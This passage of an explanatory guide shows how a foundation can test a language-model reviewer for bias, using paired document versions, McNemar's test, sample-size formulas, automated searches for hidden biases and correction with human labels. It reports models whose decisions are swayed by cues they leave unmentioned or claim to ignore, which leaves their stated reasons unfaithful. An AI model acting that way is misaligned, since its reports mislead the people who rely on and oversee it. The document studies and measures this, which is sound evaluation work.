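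A strong preference can have almost no effect on decisions. Gemma 3 preferred the confident version six times as often as the hedged one, but its average scores were 7.2 and 6.7, so nearly every paper passed either way. With a pass mark of 7, the same preference could have changed many decisions. The foundation should compare the scores and also count how many decisions change between versions at the pass mark it will use.

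Native and non-native versions scored almost the same, with ratios from 0.9 to 1.3 and no statistically significant differences in scores. Four of the six models gave native English slightly better marks for clarity, but it is defensible to consider language when judging clarity.

#### A worked example

To test whether flips favour one version, statisticians use McNemar's test, which ignores every document that passes or fails in both versions. If the cue makes no difference, each remaining document is equally likely to have flipped either way, like a tossed coin. With A documents that pass only in the first version and B that pass only in the second, the test statistic given by Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, is

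(A − B)² / (A + B)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than about 5% of the time if the cue had no effect.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21.0% of 504 papers is about 106, and 2.8% is about 14. The statistic is (106 − 14)² / 120, or about 70.5, which practically rules out chance. The net effect is 21.0 − 2.8 = 18.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 22.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to other results. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report the percentages of flips but not these statistics. The counts are rounded to whole papers.

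| Reviewing model and cue | Passed only in the confident or native version | Passed only in the hedged or non-native version | Net effect (percentage points) | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence | 106 | 14 | 18.2 | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, language | 38 | 43 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, confidence | 28 | 5 | 4.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, confidence | 76 | 51 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
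| GPT-5.5, language | 31 | 15 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

Claude's decision changed for 16% of the papers when only the language style differed (7.5% in one direction and 8.5% in the other). Noise can produce changes this evenly balanced, but they could also occur if native English helped some papers and hurt others. Scoring the same version twice would help distinguish these explanations, because if noise alone caused the changes, about as many should occur when the text stays the same.

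Confidence had nearly the same net effect on GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but Gemini's scores were much noisier. Gemini's decision flipped on almost four times as many papers, and most of those flips cancelled out, so the evidence of bias in its decisions is weaker.

With GPT-5.5, 31 papers passed only in native English and 15 only in non-native English, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe the flips for language as largely balanced. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time for one model, and about 10% of the time in at least one of six models. In a further experiment on 126 papers, GPT-5.5 also favoured native English when both versions were confident, but not when both were hedged. These results justify repeating the test on GPT-5.5 but don't establish a bias.

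When there are few flips, a result can look significant under one test but not another. In a medical example from Fagerland and colleagues, 7 of 21 children changed in one direction and 1 in the other. The statistic above gives a p-value of 0.034, while the exact test gives 0.070. They advise against the exact test because it is too cautious, and recommend a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.039 here. The mid-p test kept the false-alarm rate below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined.

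### How many pairs the test needs

The foundation should choose the number of pairs before it starts. The online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that Connor published in 1987. At the 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, the formula becomes

n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²)]² / d²

Here p is the share of documents that flip in either direction, and d is the difference between the shares that flip each way. Suppose the foundation expects 4.5% of reports to pass only with the prestigious institute's name and 1.5% only with the other name. Then p is 0.06, d is 0.03, and the test needs about 520 pairs.

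Noise can greatly increase the number of pairs needed to detect the same effect. If the shares were 11.5% and 8.5%, the net effect would still be 3 points, but the test would need about 1,740 pairs. The test would need only 54 pairs to detect an effect as large as the one confidence had on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Without a pilot, the two shares are guesses. Other approximations also give slightly different answers. The documentation for the statistics software SAS describes Miettinen's approximation as a little more accurate than Connor's but liable to underestimate the number of documents needed. The free program G*Power can also do the calculation, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

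A foundation with only a few dozen reports should compare the scores themselves, because reducing them to pass or fail discards information. If a cue raised every score by 0.4 points and the noise in the model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.49, roughly the figures for Claude, comparing average scores would need about 24 pairs, less than half as many as comparing pass/fail decisions. It would need more pairs if the cue affected some reports more than others.

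### Checking that the test works

A test that finds no bias may be unable to detect it. A positive control checks for this by running the test on a model with a known bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues introduced a bias by telling the reviewing models to put substantial weight on linguistic style and presentation, without mentioning native English. They then repeated their comparison of native and non-native versions of 126 papers.

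| Reviewing model | Ratio in favour of native English, normal prompt | Ratio with the biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The test detected the deliberate bias in the first four models, but for Qwen3 and GLM the ratios with the biased prompt were not statistically significant. Those two models may have ignored the instruction, or may not have treated native English as better style. The control therefore did not show that the test could find a language bias in them, so finding none under the normal prompt is weaker evidence that they have none. A planted bias is also usually stronger than an accidental one, so a test that detects a ratio of 4 may still miss a ratio of 1.2.

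Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied the normal prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the list of reviewer duties, the criteria and the descriptions of the scale. Claude still favoured confident papers by ratios between 7.4 and 9.0 on the same 126 papers, so the result does not depend on one wording of the prompt.

Another control checks whether the assessing model responds to merit, since a model that ignores a report's content can look unbiased. Dycke and Gurevych damaged the reasoning in 133 papers, for instance by lowering a result in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 so that it no longer supported the conclusion. None of the twelve automatic reviewing systems they tested changed its scores, tone or number of comments about soundness significantly more after this damage than after harmless edits.

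To check that the method could detect a reaction, the two researchers added an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score. The test detected its reaction on all three measures. The real systems ran on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and current models may do better. The foundation can check this by including a few reports with an obvious planted weakness, such as a sample of 80 pupils where the original had 800. If the score for "strength of evidence" doesn't fall, a small effect from the institute's name is not a reason to trust the model's assessments.

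### Are hedges part of the content?

The main objection to the result on confidence is that hedges carry information, so the two versions may not deserve the same score. The rewriting instructions prohibited the model from changing the substantive strength of any claim, but it may be impossible to add or remove hedges without doing so.

The example rewrites, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues made from their own paper, support the objection. The confident version describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The hedged version has "while seeking to preserve" instead, so a careful reviewer could fairly ask whether the method does preserve the content.

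In the content checks, the hedged versions had a factual consistency score of 0.895, the lowest of the four kinds of rewrite. When the researchers removed hedges and boosters from the texts before comparing them, the score rose to 0.935, while the score for the confident versions stayed at 0.965. So a good part of the measured difference came from the hedges and boosters, and the rewriting had left most of the other content intact. But a comparison that removes the hedges can't show whether they were part of the content. The hedged versions also still scored below the confident ones, perhaps because the list of words to remove didn't include phrases such as "seeking to".

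Two other measures, one comparing the meaning of passages and the other comparing vocabulary, were above 0.99 for both versions. Both are averages over a whole paper, so a few altered claims would hardly change them.

The objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. All six models gave the confident versions higher scores for significance, which is defensible because a firm finding matters more than a tentative one. It is harder to defend the higher scores that all six also gave them for evidence, where the prompt asked whether the experiments convincingly supported the claims. If hedges weaken a claim, it needs less support, so the hedged paper should have scored at least as well with the same experiments.

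Authors know things about their experiments that they leave out of their papers, and they may hedge because they have doubts. A reader who trusts hedged results less could therefore be right on average, even though a model added the hedges in this experiment. But the prompt told the reviewers to evaluate papers strictly on the content provided, so it is difficult to justify marking a paper down for doubts its authors might have.

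Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of hedges and boosters, using word lists and simple rules to edit the rewritten papers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all gave lower scores when the researchers added hedges to the confident versions. Removing the boosters lowered scores significantly only for Claude, which suggests that the models were mainly marking down hedging. However, adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered the scores from all three models. Words inserted by rule can make prose awkward or contradictory, which may explain part of the drop in scores after either kind of insertion. Inserting neutral phrases such as "in this study" at the same rate would have shown how much of the drop came from the insertions themselves.

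The foundation can avoid much of the difficulty by varying the hedges only in statements of results that a reader can check. If the results table gives an average gain of 4 points, "pupils gained 4 points on average" and "pupils appeared to gain 4 points on average" report the same figure. Claims about causes and about other schools should stay as they are, because hedges there may reflect real limits of the study. People who don't know the purpose of the test can then compare the two versions.

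### Themes and conclusions

A paper's style can change while most of its wording stays the same. Changing its theme produces a different study, because the theme affects the title, the research question, the choice of measures, the cited literature and the discussion. Changing its conclusion also means changing the results behind it, which appear in the text, tables, figures and abstract.

An experiment by Dycke and Gurevych shows how hard it is to change only one thing in a paper. Their software mapped which results supported which conclusions, then changed one element and adjusted the rest of the text to match. Human checkers found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended, but only 79.4% changed nothing else of importance. The checkers also often disagreed about whether an edit had damaged the paper. A test for bias is harder to construct, because it has to change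 the conclusion and keep it supported by the results, while these edits only had to break that link.

One way to test for bias toward particular conclusions is to use a pair of reports with identical methods and mirrored findings. Staff write the report as a template and fill in the results both ways, using invented numbers.

| Part of the report | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
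| Study | 40 schools, half of them in the programme | The same |
| Result | Programme pupils scored 4 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 7) | Programme pupils scored 4 points lower (95% confidence interval 1 to 7) |
| Schools that left | 4 in each group, with similar earlier scores | The same |
| Earlier research | Two studies found gains and two found losses | The same |
| Conclusion | The programme improved reading | The programme worsened reading |

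When two versions of a report give opposite results, keeping every other sentence the same can make one version stronger than the other. For example, both versions might say that the weakest schools dropped out of the programme group only. This would raise the average of the schools that stayed, which gives a reader a reason to doubt a favourable result but makes an unfavourable one more convincing. The literature review causes a similar problem if all the earlier studies found gains, because only one version would agree with them.

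An unfavourable finding can be more surprising than a favourable one, even when the two versions are otherwise identical. If the rubric lets plausibility count, the model may have a legitimate reason to score the unfavourable version lower. The staff can instead use a document that compares two programmes with made-up names and no obvious favourite, and reverse which one did better in the second version. This tests whether the model scores the document higher when a particular programme wins, but not whether it prefers good news to bad.

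Comparing the scores of existing documents is a weak substitute for a designed test of bias towards particular themes. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites work by Thelwall that found score differences between topics, such as virus and machine-learning research, but the topics that scored relatively high varied between models. If two models disagree in this way about the same documents, at least one model's scores must depart from merit, but the disagreement does not show which model's, or whether the theme is the cause.

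A test can use pairs of short, invented reports that differ only in topic, such as one on a reading test's accuracy and one on the test's effect on bilingual pupils. Adding a version of each report with a much smaller sample lets the effect of topic be compared with the effect of weaker evidence. If changing the topic moves the score by 0.3 points and cutting the sample from 800 pupils to 80 moves it by 1.2, the topic has a quarter as much effect as a serious weakness in the evidence.

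Scoring one such pair a hundred times gives a precise estimate for those two topics, but it can't separate a preference for a theme from a quirk of one example. The hundred runs therefore count as only one pair toward the sample size.

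## Searching for biases nobody has listed

A test with paired versions can find only a bias that someone thought to test for. If the model marks the reading report down because a charity paid for the study, these tests will miss it unless someone suspects that the funder matters. Published test sets have the same limit. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve predefined biases, but a model could do well on all of them and still have a bias that isn't on the list.

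Researchers have therefore tried to automate the choice of cues as well as the tests. Arcuschin and colleagues presented one such method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It looks for unverbalized biases and needs only a set of documents and the ability to prompt the assessing model.

### From documents to suspected cues

The researchers tried the method on 1,336 CVs for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In each task, the assessing model wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected the applicant.

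The software first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and groups the documents into ten clusters by their embeddings. It takes three documents from each cluster so that the 30 reflect the variety of the whole set. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 documents and proposes cues that might sway a decision, without access to the assessing model's decisions. For each cue, it also describes one edit that strengthens the cue and one that weakens it.

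A second model applies these edits to produce two versions of each document. A third model inspects up to 100 pairs per cue, and the software drops the cue if more than a quarter of those pairs contain other changes that could affect the decision. After this check and removing duplicates, 90 cues remained for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

The assessing model then judges a sample of the original documents. The software drops any cue that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, because anyone who reads the answers can already see it. The software tests the remaining cues on growing batches of paired versions, beginning with 200 documents. After each batch, the software drops any cue that the model cited in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, and applies McNemar's test to the flips.

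### False alarms when testing many cues

If 100 cues are tested at the 5% significance level and none has an effect, about five will still appear to have one. The chance of at least one false alarm is over 99% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of cues, so each of the 100 must be significant at the 0.05% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

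Checking the results after every batch creates the same problem, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues use the O'Brien–Fleming rule from clinical trials, which requires much stronger evidence early on. With 100 cues, a cue passes after half the documents only if its p-value is below about one in a million, but at the end the threshold is 0.0005. Once at least 25 decisions have flipped, the software also simulates the rest of the test and drops the cue if its chance of reaching significance is below 1%. Stopping early cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for seven models and three tasks.

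The strict threshold makes small biases harder to find. With 1,600 documents and a fifth of the decisions flipping, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of 3.1 percentage points. At the 0.1% level, the effect has to be 4.6 points for the same chance of detection.

In a further experiment with 281 cues, Gemma 2 9B approved loans for women 2.2 points more often, with a p-value of 0.003. That would be fairly strong evidence from a single planned test, but testing so many cues lowered the significance threshold to 0.00018. The researchers counted one financial cue, a lower loan-to-income ratio, as significant at 0.001, although it also missed their threshold. A cue that narrowly misses the threshold is worth testing again on new documents, where it would be the only cue tested and the result would need no correction for multiple tests.

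### What the search found

The table shows the unverbalized biases in each model. Each number is the percentage-point difference in acceptance rates in favour of the group or style named. A range means that several versions of the same cue passed the test.

| Assessing model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 2.8–5.1; Black applicants 3.0–3.7 | Ethnic minorities 3.7–6.0; minority religions 3.7 | Ethnic minorities 4.6 |
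| GPT-4.1 | Women 2.8–3.0; Black applicants 2.8–3.4 | Women 1.5–1.7 | Women 2.6–2.7; ethnic minorities 2.6–2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.7–2.8; good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Black applicants 3.3 | Women 2.1; good English 3.5; formal tone 3.3 | Ethnic minorities 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8; formal tone 4.4 | Ethnic minorities 4.7–5.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Women 3.1–3.7; Black applicants 3.5–5.1; Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2; ethnic minorities 2.0–2.2 | Women 6.0 |
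| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black applicants 2.7–3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |

Arcuschin and colleagues count 52 biases, but many are the same preference measured through different edits, such as changing a pronoun or a first name. Six of the 52 concern language. The other 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favour women or minorities. The researchers suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may overcorrect, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used only one job, so it is also unknown whether the models would favour women for work stereotypically associated with women.

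The 3.7-point gap for minority religions comes from 2,500 pairs of loan applications. In one pair, which differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It mentioned religion in only 12.4% of responses where its decision flipped.

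In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude treated the income as a sign of possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, and as a strength when it described him as African American. Few janitors earn that much, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to both versions.

Seventeen of the 52 published confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the strict tests. This is probably because the researchers used the Agresti–Caffo formula, which treats the two versions as separate samples even though they describe the same applicants. For religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while the p-value implies roughly 2.2 to 5.2. The researchers also call their effect sizes lower bounds because the strict rules exclude borderline cues. Those exclusions suggest that they missed some biases, but the effect sizes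 they reported may be too high, because a cue is more likely to pass when noise exaggerates its effect.

### Cues missing from the results

A cue missing from the table may still have affected the model's decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues break down the cues that were not reported as biases for the six models other than Grok. The software dropped 47% because the model cited them in its ordinary answers, so nobody tested whether they affected decisions. It dropped another 36% because the model cited them when its decision flipped. Only the remaining 17% had no significant effect in the tests.

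Some openly cited cues had much larger effects than anything in the table. Moving a job applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and better English raised it by 21.5 points in a separate test. An employer might defend either preference, but a cue that is irrelevant to "strength of evidence" biases the foundation's scores whether or not the model mentions it. The foundation should therefore run such a search without the 30% limit and record separately how often the model cites each cue.

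The filter also counts a cue as cited when a model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, in one case calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such remarks can push a cue over the 30% limit and out of the results. But a model can still be influenced by something after writing that it will ignore it, as Claude was by the bet on giraffes' spots. Grok's row in the table may therefore be short more because it discusses applicants' backgrounds freely than because its decisions are even-handed.

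### Searching through mistakes and preferences

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for new biases in the assessing model's mistakes. The method needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be correct, and a short list of known biases (the paper used seven). A larger "teacher" model rewrites each wrong answer to exploit one of these biases, for example by making it longer. The assessing model then picks the answer it judges better and explains its choice. If it picks the wrong one, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher uses this explanation to name the bias that might be responsible.

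To check a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate set of 620 pairs so that the bias would favor them. If the assessing model's error rate rises, the candidate is added to the list for the next round. After up to four rounds, the researchers had found between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open-weight models, including a preference for new or unusual information. The rewrites raised error rates by 6.9 points on average.

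These counts are not comparable with the 52 above, because Lai and colleagues kept any candidate that raised the error rate at all, without testing for significance. Chance alone would raise the error rate for about half of the candidates that have no real effect. With Qwen3 8B, making the wrong answers more elaborate raised the error rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but a candidate called "moral licensing" raised it only to 37.1%, a difference of two or three answers in 620.

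The rewrites also made the wrong answers longer. On another set of answers, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewritten answers back to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. This removed most of the increase, although the researchers conclude that length is not the key cause. Cutting an answer short may also make it look worse, so the remaining three-point increase could understate the effect of the other biases.

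The foundation would struggle to use this method, because nobody has an answer key for the strength of evidence in a reading report. The teacher's ideas also come from the model's explanations, which often leave out the real cause.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for patterns in language models' verdicts. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the two answers in each of 27,734 pairs, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference using a few of 32 recurring features. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature from five strong examples, and 18 of the 32 descriptions held up on further examples.

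All three models tended to prefer answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. This preference is not on the usual lists of biases, and it could affect the score of a report that dwells on what its authors don't know. But the result is a correlation, so confirming it would require comparing paired versions of the same text.

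The 18 features also leave much of the models' behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 32 features predicted the models' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66. A network trained directly on the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but almost none of its features had a description that held up. The embeddings therefore contain much information about the verdicts that nobody can yet describe.

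Wedgwood and colleagues report larger differences between GPT-5.1 and people on legal and academic questions from Reddit. On those questions, however, the model agreed with people on only about 30% of choices between two answers, whereas random guessing would give 50%. It would be worth ruling out reversed labels before relying on these results.

### Looking inside the model

If an assessing model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* with four open-weight models that screened job applicants. They gave each model texts that differed in a person's race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction in which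 the groups' activations differ.

To test whether this direction influences decisions, they edited every activation v while the model assessed a CV:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 2 and 6, m is 4, and the edit moves every activation to 4 along this direction without changing anything else. If a gap in interview rates then disappears, the model was relying on that information.

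With a simple prompt, the gaps between Black and White candidates were below 2 percentage points. When the researchers added details about Meta to the prompt, Mistral Small's gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even though all the prompts warned against discrimination. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting.

The edit also worked on anonymised CVs that hinted at race only through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. A preference based on the college's reputation or location would probably have remained after the edit, so this suggests that the models had inferred race. However, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

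The method can't be used on a model available only through a company's service. It also needs labelled examples of the two groups, so it can't discover a cue that nobody has named, but it can show that a named cue has an effect where nobody expected one, as with the colleges. The effect of the company details also matters for black-box searches, because a foundation that tests a shortened version of its prompt may miss a bias that appears only with the full one.

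### What the searches can miss

A search that relies on a model to propose biases can find only the ones that model suggests. If o3 learned from much the same text as the assessing model, it may treat a preference for upbeat reports as ordinary good judgement and never propose it as a bias. Its suggestions also depend on the prompt, which told o3 to pay special attention to factors that should not matter and gave protected attributes as an example. This may partly explain why most of the findings concern gender and ethnicity. Results also vary between runs. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice.

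Arcuschin and colleagues tested their software by secretly instructing Gemma 3 27B to decide according to a particular cue. The software detected 34 of 40 such biases. But the researchers took the cues from a list the software had generated, and they told the model to always approve or always reject. The test therefore shows that the software can usually confirm a strong bias already on its list, but not how many biases the list misses.

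Requiring each edit to change only the cue being tested narrows the search further. The quality check removed 235 of 556 cues, including CV length, wordiness and the prestige of an applicant's school. Shortening a CV removed achievements, and some edits to school prestige replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree. Dropping these cues was right, but most of those that remain can be conveyed by a name or a sentence. The features that distinguish one report from another are often harder to isolate.

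Some questionable edits also passed. In one application for a holiday loan, the formal version has "diligently managing my finances" where the casual version has "pretty good about handling my money". The formal version also mentions a family in its sentence about the holiday. The two versions make different claims, so formality may account for only part of Gemma 3 27B's 4.4-point preference.

Long documents on abstract themes remain largely untested. The prompts with edited applications averaged about 680 tokens, roughly a page, and the other two searches used answers to chatbot questions. None of the three searches tested whether a long report scores differently because it is about harm rather than progress. A change of theme would probably also fail the quality check.

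A foundation with a few dozen reports can't run the whole procedure. Even 200 pairs, tested at the 0.1% level, would reliably reveal only net effects of about 13 points or more. But collecting suggestions takes little work. The staff could ask models from two developers, and a few people who often read such reports, what might sway a score without being relevant to the criterion. Before seeing any scores, they could choose the four most plausible suggestions, then write short invented reports to test each suggestion at a significance level of 1.25%.

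## Using human judgements to measure and correct the bias

Paired versions are hard to make for a theme, so the foundation needs another way to find out whether its model treats two themes alike. It can ask people to assess a sample of the real documents on the same criterion and compare their reference judgements with the model's verdicts. The staff then only have to guess which groups of documents the model might treat differently, not which detail sways it.

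Suppose the foundation wants to know whether studies of harm meet its standard of evidence less often than studies of benefit. Its model passes or fails each study in an archive of 1,000 published studies, 500 on harm and 500 on benefit. The foundation can pay people to read 200 of them.

### Collecting reference judgements

The staff should choose the 200 at random. If they pick studies whose scores look odd, they will find many errors without learning how common errors are. Asking the model which documents it found difficult doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation between models' ratings of an item's difficulty and how often they got it wrong was only 0.18 to 0.31, and one model put all 250 items in the two easiest categories. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025)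 found only minor differences between random sampling and two methods that favour doubtful items. A sample that favours some documents is still usable if the staff know each document's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

The staff should draw 100 studies from each theme separately. This matters most when one theme is rare. If only 5% of the archive dealt with harm, a simple random sample of 200 would contain about ten such studies. If the staff also suspect that framing affects the assessments, they can divide each theme into cautiously and confidently worded studies and draw 50 from each of the four groups, though smaller groups give less certain results. The assessing model should not do the sorting, because its mistakes about a study's theme could be related to its mistakes about the study's quality.

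The human assessors get the same text and rubric as the model. They shouldn't know the authors' names, that the foundation is comparing themes, or the model's verdict, since people tend to defer to a verdict they have seen. The theme is impossible to hide, but mixing the two sets of studies prevents tiredness or growing strictness from affecting one theme more than the other.

At least two people should assess each study independently. Suppose that each of them passes 40% of the studies and that they agree on 84%. Two people who passed 40% at random would agree on 52% (0.4² + 0.6²), so 84% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

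(0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.67

The staff should calculate how often the assessors agree on each theme. If they agree much less often about studies of harm, a vague rubric may explain why the model matches them poorly on that theme. A third person can settle disputed cases using a rule the staff wrote beforehand. Dropping those cases would make the human standard look more certain, but it would also remove the borderline studies, where the model is probably most likely to make mistakes.

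### Comparing groups

For documents with numerical scores, the staff subtract the human score from the model's score for every document in the sample and average the differences within each theme. If the model scores both themes 0.3 points too high on average, the error cancels out when the foundation compares them. If the averages differ between themes, the model has a differential error, which biases the comparison.

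*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) illustrates the problem with a short calculation. If a model scores one group δ/2 too high and another group of equal size δ/2 too low, the errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by δ. In the archive, scores 0.2 points too high for studies of benefit and 0.2 too low for studies of harm would leave the overall average right but create a false gap of 0.4.

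*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that a regression on model-made labels is unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the variables in it, so the condition is harder to meet in an analysis with more variables. Bias from another cue can also create a false difference between themes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues moved models' annotations by 12 to 13 points. If prestigious institutes published most of the studies of benefit, a shift like that would look like a difference in quality between the two themes, even if the theme itself had no effect on the model's assessments.

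### A false gap between two themes

When a model gives pass/fail verdicts, its sensitivity is the share of deserving documents that it passes, and its specificity is the share of undeserving documents that it fails. Suppose a model assesses studies of benefit (theme A) and studies of harm (theme B), and 40% of the studies on each theme deserve to pass. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 on theme A, while on theme B its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95.

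| | Theme A (benefit) | Theme B (harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that deserve to pass | 200 | 200 |
| – of which the model passes | 180 | 160 |
| Studies that deserve to fail | 300 | 300 |
| – of which the model passes | 30 | 15 |
| All studies the model passes | 210 (42%) | 175 (35%) |
| Correct verdicts | 450 (90%) | 445 (89%) |

The model is almost equally accurate on both themes, so checking overall agreement would not reveal a problem. But its pass rates differ by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.1 points (z ≈ 2.3, p ≈ 0.02). The foundation would conclude that research on harm is weaker, although the two sets of studies are equally good.

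The gap arises because the errors on theme A mostly cancel out (20 deserving studies fail and 30 undeserving ones pass), whereas on theme B 40 deserving studies fail and only 15 undeserving ones pass. If θ is the true pass rate, the model's pass rate is

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

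Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For the archive it gives

- theme A: (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40
- theme B: (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

Each theme needs its own error rates. If the staff pooled the themes, they would get a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.925. The formula would then give 44.5% for theme A and 35.5% for theme B, widening the false gap from 7 points to 9. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against this in comparisons of AI models, where evaluators often use one set of error rates for all the models. It suggests comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between groups and treating a large difference as a warning. But a small difference doesn't rule out bias.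 The quantity is 0.80 for theme A and would also be 0.80 for a theme with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, yet at a true pass rate of 40% the model would pass 42% of the first and 37% of the second.

Equal error rates don't make the raw figures accurate. If the model had theme A's error rates on both themes and the true pass rates were 50% and 40%, the foundation would see 50% and 42%, a difference of 8 percentage points instead of 10.

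The formula corrects pass rates but not individual verdicts. It can't identify the 40 deserving studies of harm that the model failed, so it is useful for drawing a conclusion about the archive but doesn't help an applicant whose proposal the model rejected.

### How much a small sample can tell

The example assumed that the staff know the model's error rates. In practice, the staff have to estimate these rates from 100 studies per theme, of which about 40 deserve to pass and 60 to fail. A sensitivity of 0.80 estimated from 40 studies has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

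Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the uncertainty in the observed pass rate. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate among n documents, q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ deserving documents, and q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ undeserving ones. The denominator makes a weak model costly. As sensitivity and specificity approach the values for guessing, it approaches zero and the variance explodes.

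For the archive, the standard errors are 4.7 points for theme A and 5.0 for theme B. The corrected gap is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points. So the foundation can withdraw its claim that research on harm is weaker, but it can't claim that the two themes are equally good. Using only the 200 human verdicts would have given an interval of about ±14 points, so the model's 1,000 verdicts added almost no precision.

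That result is common at this level of accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested seven assessing models on comparisons of chatbot answers. Adding verdicts from any of them, even an unlimited number, would not have made the estimates more precise than the same number of human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to improving precision. On an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to improve it.

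They also mention that about 200 human labels can give a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but this figure comes from a favourable case. Their example has a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9 and an observed pass rate of 30%, which makes the corrected rate zero. A pass rate can't be negative, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. With an observed rate of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide.

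Allocating the human assessors' time better can help a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of either the deserving or the undeserving documents, depending on which group's error rate contributes more uncertainty. The foundation can follow this advice only approximately, because it doesn't know which studies deserve to pass until people have read them.

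### Adding the average difference

The formula above works only for categories. For numerical scores, the staff can use a simpler correction known as prediction-powered inference. They take the model's average over all the documents and add the average human-minus-model difference from the labelled sample:

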